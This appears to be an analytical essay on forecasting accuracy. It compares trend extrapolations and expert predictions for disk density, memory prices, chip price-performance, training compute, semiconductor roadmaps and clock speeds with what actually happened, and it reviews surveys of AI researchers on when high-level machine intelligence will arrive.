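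Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model would have shown that a disk price forecast could be far off. Using the drift and noise they measured for hard disks, and assuming 20 years of past data, a forecast made in 2009 puts the 2016 price at about $3 per terabyte. The true price was 13 times higher, a miss of 2.6 standard deviations, or 1.9 after allowing for runs of good and bad years. An error that large is unusual but within the range the model allows.

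### Computation per dollar

*Price-performance*, the amount of computation that a dollar buys, has stayed closer to its trend. Rieber and Muehlhauser found that ordinary processors were still on their exponential trend about a decade after clock speeds stalled in 2004. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* used data on chips released up to 2021 and estimated a doubling every 2.07 years for graphics processors of the kind used in AI research.

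We can test that rate against newer data. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar improved 2.5-fold, the same amount the older trend would have predicted. A line fitted through all twelve quarters is a little steeper, with a doubling every 1.7 years and a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3. The exact match is partly luck, because the older study compared chip models and the newer one weights each model by its sales.

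Price-performance grew less steadily than the total suggests. It barely improved between early 2023 and mid-2024, which left the extrapolation about a year ahead of reality. Price-performance then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period the growth looks smooth. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so its price-performance is about 37 times as high, a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

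A price also includes the seller's profit, which can change for reasons unrelated to engineering. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay a large profit margin.

### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of DRAM fell by about 36% a year. In 2025 the price started to rise steeply because the industry could not make enough memory for AI data centres. In June 2026 IDC, a market research firm, also attributed the rise to the main producers holding back expansion to protect their profits.

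Even forecasts for the current quarter were far too low. TrendForce, another research firm, predicts changes in contract prices, which large buyers negotiate each quarter. It first expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 8–13% in the last quarter of 2025. At the end of October, it raised this to 18–23% in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). A month later the forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95% in *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026).

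TrendForce projected a further rise of 58–63% for the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year*. This time the forecast may have been too high, since TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reported that average DRAM prices rose by 47%. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) projected a rise of only 13–18% for the third quarter, because makers of phones and computers could not afford much more.

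If prices followed the last of these estimates for each quarter, they rose about fivefold in a year. The old trend predicted a fall of a third, so it was wrong by a factor of eight. In the random-walk model with 20 years of data, one standard deviation for a one-year DRAM forecast is a factor of about 1.5, so the error was more than five standard deviations. Under this model, such an error was far less likely than the failure of the disk trend. Prices rose even more on the spot market, where traders buy small lots for immediate delivery. One common type of chip went from about $3.20 in March 2025 to $74.10 about a year later, according to PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%*.

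In August 2026 the computer scientist Daniel Lemire published charts that put the price of a unit of memory back at its 2007 level. The DRAM trend, extended from 2007, implied a price about 5,000 times lower. The shortage explains only a small part of that gap. TechSpot (2026), which reported Lemire's charts, also cites an estimate by the bank J.P. Morgan that memory prices had risen by more than 400%, to over five times their level at the start of 2024. If the two figures are comparable, prices before the shortage were already up to a thousand times higher than the old trend implied. Rieber and Muehlhauser had noticed years earlier that DRAM prices were falling more slowly.

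The shortage also upset forecasts for other products. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) kept the official forecasts for phones and computers but added two gloomier scenarios, the worse of which had sales falling by a high single-digit percentage. Two months later IDC said the outlook was already worse than that. It expected phone makers to ship 1.1 billion devices in 2026, about 13% fewer than in 2025, and no relief before mid-2027, according to MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026). By August the expected fall was 16.7% (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, 2026).

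In December 2026, IDC forecast a 14% fall in 2026 and a further 12.6% fall in 2027. It expects phones to cost $682 on average in 2027, with prices going up by 28.7% in 2026 and by 16.5% the year after. IDC estimates that AI customers have tied up about half of the available memory capacity, and it now expects relief only in the second half of 2028 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The earliest date for relief moved back by at least a year in ten months.

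### Training computation

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that training computation for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. OpenAI said the trend was worth preparing for as long as it continued, but did not say how long that would be. Carey took up that question within two months in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018).

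The trend had to slow because spending could not have kept up with it. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold each year. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, falling prices account for only 1.4-fold growth a year, so spending has to grow about eightfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to $10 trillion within seven years.

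Growth did turn out to be slower, with a doubling time of 5.7 months over the longer period from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. If that rate also applied in 2018 and 2019, training computation grew about 390,000-fold between 2018 and 2026. OpenAI's rate would have given about 320 million-fold, which is about 800 times too much. That error equals about four years of growth at Epoch AI's rate. The 5.7-month doubling time, measured in 2022, was much more accurate. Extended from 2022 to 2026, it predicts a 340-fold rise, against roughly 625-fold at Epoch AI's rate, an error of less than five months of growth.

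Epoch AI also finds that the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4 in the growth of training computation, so forecasting that growth mainly means predicting how much companies will spend.

### Hits and misses by horizon and quantity

The next table shows the main results. The rows for Kryder, Kryder and Kim, and IHS are published forecasts, while the other rows extend a measured rate of change to a later date.

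| Quantity and forecast | Made | Due | Predicted | Actual | Error as a factor | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, Moore's two-year doubling | 1975 | 2017 | 137 billion | 85 billion | 1.6 too high | 1.4 |
| Disk density, Kryder | 2005 | 2009 | 400–500 Gb/in² | 530 Gb/in² | slightly low | under 1 |
| Disk density, Kryder | 2005 | 2011 | 1,000 Gb/in² | 750 Gb/in² | 1.3 too high | 3–4 |
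| Disk density, IHS | 2012 | 2016 | 1,800 Gb/in² | 1,100 Gb/in² | 1.6 too high | about 7 |
| Two-platter drive, Kryder and Kim | 2009 | 2020 | 40 TB | 2 TB | 20 too high | about 21 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, older trend | 2023 | 2025 | 2.5-fold rise | 2.5-fold rise | none | none |
| DRAM price, long-run trend | 2007 | 2026 | 5,000-fold fall | no fall | 5,000 too low | not yet reached |
| Training computation, 2018 rate | 2018 | 2026 | 320 million-fold rise | 390,000-fold rise | 800 too high | about 4 |
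| Training computation, 2022 rate | 2022 | 2026 | 340-fold rise | 625-fold rise | 1.8 too low | 0.4 |

Shorter forecasts were generally more accurate. Most that looked four years ahead or less were close, especially when the technology already existed in a laboratory, as with Kryder's forecast for 2009. But how far ahead a forecast looked explains only part of the difference. A four-year forecast by IHS was off by seven years, TrendForce missed badly within a single quarter, and the 42-year extrapolation of transistor counts was among the most accurate.

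The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the type of quantity being forecast. Transistor counts depend mostly on what engineers can build, and engineers found several ways to keep adding transistors. Prices also depend on demand, profit margins and the number of factories, all of which can change much faster than manufacturing methods. Disk density is an engineering quantity too, but forecasts of it failed because progress came to depend on one difficult technology just as the market for disks was shrinking.

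The two ways of measuring error also rank the forecasts differently. OpenAI's rate was wrong by a factor of 800 and Kryder and Kim's by a factor of 20, but measured in time, OpenAI's error is half the length of its forecast and Kryder and Kim's is nearly twice the length of theirs.

The transistor count also looks like a safer forecast in hindsight, because Moore's law is famous partly for having lasted. Disks had the more impressive record in 2005, when Scientific American described the progress of processors as "a snail's pace" by comparison. A forecaster choosing between the two trends then would have had good reason to trust the one for disks.

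## How roadmaps and investment kept hardware on trend

Unlike most forecasters, chip makers could help make their own predictions come true. From 1992 they published a joint schedule for the next fifteen years of chip development, and suppliers and research funders planned around it.

### How the roadmaps worked

A new generation of chips needs new printing equipment, materials, test machines and design software. Different companies make these, and each product takes years to develop. They all have to be ready at about the same time. A published roadmap showed each supplier what the others were aiming for.

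According to Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, planning for the roadmaps began in 1987 with workshops for SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association brought about 200 people from industry, universities and government to a three-day meeting in Texas, with Gordon Moore as general chair. Eleven working groups covered areas including lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), wiring and packaging. Almost 300 people attended the next meeting in 1994. Its organisers took Moore's law to mean a fourfold rise every three years, and assumed it would hold for another fifteen years. Many experts doubted this, but the group kept the old rate because it could not agree on how to model a slowdown.

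Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) lists 839 volunteer experts, more than half of them from chip makers. Its tables gave figures for every year to 2007, and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016. They covered the spacing of wires, the length of transistors, the number of transistors on a chip, clock speed, supply voltage and the cost of each connecting pin. The dates referred to the first two companies to reach volume production, so the tables described the most advanced chips, not typical ones.

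Colours marked how hard each figure would be to reach. White meant that manufacturers had a manufacturing solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody did. The industry called the point where the cells turned red the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition put it at 2005, and the 2001 edition warned that chip makers could hit it as early as 2003. The experts expected the industry to reach some of the red values late and others never.

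SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set research priorities. The 1992 edition also divided the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography and 25% for metal wiring and etching, which gave the makers of each kind of equipment a budget to work to.

*Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) describes a case where this planning seems to have mattered. A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it, from the channel that carries the current. The layer got thinner with each generation, and in 1971 Carver Mead calculated that it would leak too much current at about 5 nanometres. By 1991 Moore was asking what the industry would do, but nobody acted until the international roadmap set out the problem and governments put roughly $1 billion into nanotechnology research. Chip makers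 then introduced strained silicon (stretched so that current flows faster) in 2003, a new insulator in 2007 and the FinFET, a transistor with a raised channel, in 2011.

The roadmap's dates for these fixes were fairly good. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) correctly projected the new insulator in fast processors in 2007 or later. The ITRS also projected that designs such as the FinFET might enter production by about 2007, which was four years too early. Gargini chairs the IRDS, the successor to the ITRS, so he is not a neutral judge of what roadmaps achieved. But he also reports that researchers had proposed strained silicon and FinFETs long before, and that the Belgian institute IMEC built prototypes after SEMATECH declined to.

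### Was Moore's law self-fulfilling?

Mollick calls Moore's law a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it. A chip maker that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years must do the same or lose sales. Gargini recalls that by the early 1980s everyone knew when the next generation of memory chips was due, and companies around the world released very similar products within a few months of each other.

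One objection is that a schedule cannot produce progress by itself. Car makers could not reach 1,600 miles per gallon just by publishing a roadmap to it. Growth has also been exponential at levels of computing that chip roadmaps did not cover. A supercomputer depends on memory, networks, cooling and software as well as chips, yet the fastest machines doubled in speed about every 1.3 years from 1965 to 2015. On this view, computing grows exponentially because three factors combine. Chips consist of many copies of one simple part, so shrinking the part yields more computation. Engineers remove whatever else slows the machine down. And a growing number of users pays for the next round of improvements.

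The dates support the objection, since transistor counts had been doubling for three decades before the first industry roadmap. The growth of whole computer systems is weaker evidence, because computer makers and programmers also planned around Moore's law.

The roadmaps' public schedules may have encouraged companies to try to arrive early, but they did not fix the rate of progress, because the industry ran ahead of some targets and fell short of others. The 1994 edition scheduled features of 0.13 micrometres for 2004, but chip makers had them in production in 2001. Roadmap committees kept expecting the time between generations to return from two years to three. Kahng's slides repeat this prediction for memory chips and add, "so we have said before". The 1994 edition was too optimistic about memory capacity. It extended the old DRAM trend to 2010, and the industry missed that target by a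 factor of eight.

### More researchers, more money and many small improvements

The steady doubling also required a growing amount of work. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measured research effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If progress is proportional to effort, a research staff as large as that of the early 1970s would need about 36 years for one doubling today.

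Factories became more expensive too. Gargini puts the cost of a fully equipped plant at $600–800 million in the 1990s and at $2–3 billion or more by 2002–2003. Companies with yearly revenues of around $1 billion could no longer afford one, and paid specialist manufacturers to make their chips. The industry could keep spending because its sales had grown by more than 15% a year for several decades, according to Spencer and Seidel. Cheaper transistors brought in more customers, whose money paid for the next generation. Once disk makers' sales began to fall, they had less money to develop better disks, and slower improvement brought in fewer customers.

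Rising effort explains how the trend continued as each step got harder, but not why effort grew at about the rate needed to keep the trend steady. A shared target of doubling every two years may explain that, because companies that believe they must meet it will spend whatever that takes, if they can.

A trend may also be smooth because it adds up many separate improvements. Suppose a single source of progress delivers an average of 40% a year, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If sixteen independent sources each delivered an average of 2.5% instead, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the total would still average 40% a year. Its standard deviation would fall to 5 points, because good years for some sources would partly offset bad years for others.

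Transistor counts grew steadily partly through luck, but also because they had several sources of growth, and engineers could rely more on one when another weakened. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) reports that since 2007 the density of transistors in actual products had risen 1.6-fold per generation rather than twofold. Over the same period, chips grew larger. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, notes that recent server processors had reached about 530 square millimetres, twice the size that the roadmap's model assumed. Engineers had fewer alternatives for increasing clock speed.

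### The clock-speed forecasts

A processor works in steps timed by a clock signal, and a clock speed of one gigahertz (GHz) means a billion steps a second. Before 2001, the roadmaps projected that clock speeds would keep doubling every two years, or growing 41% a year. According to Kahng's slides, this growth had two sources. Transistors became about 1.4 times faster with each generation, and designers gained another factor of 1.4 by having signals pass through fewer transistors in each step.

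By 2001 designers had almost exhausted the second source, because each step has to be long enough to do useful work. The roadmap committee responded by tying its forecast of clock speed to transistor speed, which it expected to rise by 17% a year. The 2001 tables started at 1.7 GHz and projected 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010, 19.3 GHz for 2013 and 28.8 GHz for 2016.

The 2001 ITRS roadmap forecast clock speeds of 19.3 GHz for 2013. Ordinary processors levelled off at about 3.5 GHz. The 2013 edition gave 5.5 GHz for high-performance server processors, and even by that measure the forecast was 3.5 times too high. At the 4% annual growth ITRS expected in 2013, clock speeds would take another 32 years to reach 19.3 GHz. The 2001 forecast for transistors was too low, but only by about two years of growth. It was 4.4 billion on a high-performance processor in 2013, and the 2013 edition gave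 7.1 billion.

An older roadmap, which Rusu (2001) reproduced in a presentation for Intel, forecast slower growth. Its figures start at almost the same speed in 2001, 1.6 GHz, but rise only to 2.0 GHz in 2004 and 2.7 GHz in 2008. They are for signals that cross the whole chip, which are slower than the local signals in the 2001 tables, so the two forecasts are not quite comparable. Still, the older one was much closer to the speeds of real processors.

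The committee lowered its growth rate in stages:

| Edition | Growth in clock speed per year | Main reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | 41% | Past trend |
| 2001 | 24% to 2010, then 16% | Little left to gain from shorter steps |
| 2007 | 8% | A limit of 130 watts per chip |
| 2011 and 2013 | 4% | Leakage from faster transistors |

The 2005 edition's forecast was the least excusable, because it projected that clock speeds would grow about 17% a year until 2022 when they had already stalled.

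### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The reason was heat. Each time a transistor switches, it charges and discharges a tiny store of electricity, and the power this takes is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the size of the store), V the supply voltage and f the number of switches per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower the voltage by the same proportion. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip runs faster and gives off no more heat than before. This is *Dennard scaling*.

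Dennard scaling works only as long as the voltage keeps falling. If engineers shrink the transistor but keep the voltage the same, the power per transistor changes by a factor of 0.7 (capacitance) × 1 (voltage squared) × 1.4 (clock frequency), which leaves it about the same as before. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat then about doubles every generation. To avoid this, designers have to limit the clock speed.

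Supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls, by a factor of ten or more for each tenth of a volt at room temperature. According to Kahng's slides, the 2001 roadmap projected that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts to 0.4 by 2016 while leakage rose a thousandfold. Designers could not accept so much wasted power, so they did not lower the voltage that far.

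Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in 1974 that this leakage would not shrink along with the transistor, so the experts of 2001 knew about the problem. They did not know whether someone would find a way round it, as engineers later did with the gate insulator. Kahng mentioned in his slides that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016.

Chip makers used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip and ran them in parallel at the same clock speed. This helps only with work that can be split up. If a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that must happen in order, adding cores can't make it more than ten times faster. Graphics processors do much more work in parallel, and Gargini credits them with returning computer performance to its historical trend. A forecast of total computation could therefore succeed even after the forecast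 of clock speed had failed.

### Forecasts or targets?

Whether the clock-speed tables were bad forecasts depends partly on whether they were meant as forecasts or as targets. ITRS said its 2001 edition "predicts the main trends" and gives the industry's best current estimates, but it also called the figures targets, written "in the spirit of a challenge". The organisers based the main tables partly on the goal of keeping up the historical pace, and used them to counter the working groups' conservatism. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the project's tensions.

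A footnote in Kahng's later paper gives an example of this tension. When the committee cut its figure for clock growth to 8% a year in 2007, actual speeds were already flattening. Its members considered a rate of zero, but felt that this would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed, so they published a figure they had good reason to think was too high. That can be sensible in a plan, because a target that is too high wastes some research money, while one that is too low may leave the whole industry without the equipment it needs. But outsiders should not have read the tables as what the experts believed.

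ITRS warned that treating every number as certain would be "a serious mistake". But nobody reached the clock speeds, so they failed as targets as well as forecasts. The 2001 edition's design chapter even gave a reason to doubt them, predicting that by about 2012, limits on power would allow a chip to switch on only 2–6% of its logic at a time.

### Which of these conditions AI has

Investment in AI is also growing. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, or 150-fold in four years. At 15% a year, the chip industry's sales would have taken 36 years to grow that much. Investment can therefore sustain the trend in training computation for a while, but probably not for the half-century that it sustained the trend in transistor counts.

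No industry body publishes an equivalent of the roadmap tables for AI, a joint schedule of what systems should be able to do in each of the next fifteen years, and it is hard to see how one could. Chip makers could divide a target for transistor density into a wire spacing, an insulator thickness and a cost per wafer, and give each to people who knew how to work on it. Nobody knows how to divide an ability such as running a company or writing a good novel into specifications like these. AI developers can plan how much computation to buy, and their suppliers can plan around that, but these plans still set targets for hardware rather than for abilities.

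## What experts predicted about AI, and when it happened

Early forecasters of AI abilities had no roadmap or trend line, so they relied mostly on judgement. In the most famous example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk, which he published the following year with Allen Newell, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, so the delay was three times the length of the forecast. Kryder and Kim's forecast for disk drives, one of the worst hardware misses, was late by about twice its length. Later predictions by AI researchers look much better, at least over short periods, and their recent mistakes have mostly been to expect advances later than they happened.

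### The early predictions

Others shared Simon's optimism. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

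Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their original sources, and some turned out to be weaker evidence of hype than their reputation suggests. People often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. In an even more famous line, from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

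Early optimism about AI rested partly on a belief, held by many of the first researchers, that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do almost nothing else. Anyone who had used chess to forecast general intelligence would have been wrong about both the date and what mastering chess would show.

Famous predictions are also a biased sample. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to publish their expectations. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within "the next decade or two". He was right, but his forecast is much less famous than Simon's.

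The main collection of dated predictions of human-level AI has 65 entries, and 46 of them come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an earlier version of the collection in 2012 and found that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. This suggests that expertise added little, although experts from other circles might have given different dates.

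Surveys avoid part of this problem because they include people who would never have published a prediction. In the earliest one Muehlhauser found, from 1972, Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence by 1992, 32% between 1992 and 2022, and 42% after 2022. So even near the peak of the early hype, almost three-quarters of these specialists expected it to take more than 20 years.

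### Surveys of AI researchers

Muehlhauser knew of no further survey of this kind until 2005. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a later one, in which the median estimate was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, have run the largest series of surveys. For the first, in 2016, they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defines *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, as the point when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing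 a bestseller.

They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 participants, and again in October 2023. That time they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading venues, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for all three surveys:

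| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance that machines can do all jobs | 50% chance that machines can do all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The researchers calculate each date from the respondents' estimates. Each respondent gives three, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's estimates and then average everyone's curves. The date is the year in which the averaged curve passes 50%.

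Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive within 15 years and the other half are certain that it will take more than 100. The averaged curve then stays at 50% from year 15 to year 100, and the headline date could be any year in between, though nobody expects HLMI in those years. In practice, analysts using different methods have given the 2016 survey's date as 2056 and as 2061.

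The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was launched. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. The 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares predictions for 18 of the tasks with the 2016 results. The predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later, even though the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved earlier. One reason may be that the researchers kept every old task in the survey, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. If the 2016 respondents expected AI to do a task by 2019, asking in 2023 how many more years it will take can only produce a later date.

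Another team surveyed researchers in late 2019 and got a similar date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, under a slightly easier definition that requires machines to do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. Some of these researchers had also answered in 2016. Their group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

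Because response rates were low, the researchers who answered may not have been representative. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote that its results were coming soon.

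The main dates forecast in these surveys are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and its absence is consistent with that forecast.

### How wording changes the dates

In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because a job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in all three surveys in the table.

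Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the two questions differed. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they answered the question about tasks, but not the one about jobs. Before the question about jobs, they also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although both questions were only about what would be feasible.

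The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of HLMI, while the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. Although both questions were meant to produce the same probability curve, in 2023 the first group's curve reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

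The 2016 survey had the same problem. Respondents asked to name the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 40 years away, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. For writing a top-forty pop song, the first group said ten years, while the second gave a 27.5% chance within ten years. But Levermore (2023), who later scored the 2016 survey, compared the two ways of asking for ten of the narrower tasks and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

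Grace and colleagues also tried something closer to trend extrapolation, asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher says the field has covered a third of the distance in five years, the rest should take another ten at the same pace. The median answer implied 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for jobs. That estimate might be too long, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half. But respondents had to guess the distance, because there is no scale for measuring it.

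These effects are large compared with the changes over time. The HLMI date moved by one year over six years of AI research, but by 69 years when the question asked about jobs instead of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity among the main limitations of expert surveys. It suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they saw the question. Someone who extrapolates transistor counts also has to make choices, such as which chips to include, but the resulting forecast does not depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability.

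### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The narrower milestones are easier to check. In February 2023, six and a half years after the first survey, Levermore reviewed all 32. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to. To allow for that year, he compared what AI labs had publicly achieved with the survey's forecasts for five and a half years ahead.

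He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones. Adding up the researchers' probabilities, he estimated that they had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for giving every milestone a 50% chance.

Levermore then tested whether different dates would have scored better. If every milestone had been due 1.5 times later, the score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and if they had been due 1.5 times sooner, it would have worsened to 0.29. This is evidence against the idea that AI experts are always too optimistic, because if they had been, later dates should have improved the score. The differences may be smaller than he reports, since applying his scoring rule to the median dates he lists again gives 0.21 for the original forecasts, but about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the sooner ones.

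Levermore used a crude rule, rounding each probability down to the last forecast point before the deadline. For example, researchers gave a 10% chance of AI writing simple Python programs within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. The deadline was five and a half years, so this counts as a 10% forecast, though the researchers would presumably have said something nearer 25%. The rounding matters little for the total score, which is 0.22 with straight lines drawn between the points instead.

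The forecasts were better on the overall pace of progress than on which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, so it is a harsh standard, but it shows that most of the researchers' success lay in getting the total right. They did have some idea of the order. If one deals out the same probabilities among the milestones at random, the average score is 0.27. (Levermore tried this once and got 0.31.)

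The total was right partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI reached six milestones that had only a 10% chance under the scoring rule, including transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended factual questions. It did not reach four others that researchers had given at least an even chance, three of them video games and the fourth folding laundry. Levermore concludes that AI progressed faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

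The games may look late partly because experts were asked what a lab *could* do in a year, but he could only see what labs had done and disclosed. If no leading lab spent a year on Angry Birds, the milestone counts as a miss even if it was feasible.

Such judgements greatly affect the score. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. He judged that by February 2023 AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, or translate as well as an untrained bilingual person. If he had judged that it could do both, the score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than giving every milestone a 50% chance.

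Thirty-two questions is also a small sample, and only eight had reached the date by which the median researcher gave even odds. For 15 of the 32, that date was exactly ten years away, in 2026, which looks more like a round number than a calculation. Levermore also scored only the half of respondents who had named years. The other half, who had given probabilities, were mostly more cautious, and their earliest deadline was also in 2026.

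The forecasts were modestly successful over about six years. Levermore warns that this may be only weak evidence that forecasts for several decades away will be accurate.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Researchers thought mathematics would be among the last skills AI acquired. In 2016 they estimated a 50% chance that AI would match the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard American mathematics contest, within 35 years. They gave the same odds that it would routinely prove new theorems publishable in top journals within 50 years.

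In the 2023 survey, the forecast for the theorems fell to 22 years. The survey also included a new, harder task, in which AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". Researchers expected this to take 27 years, or until about 2050, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks. They expected robots to be able to install the wiring in a new house ten years sooner.

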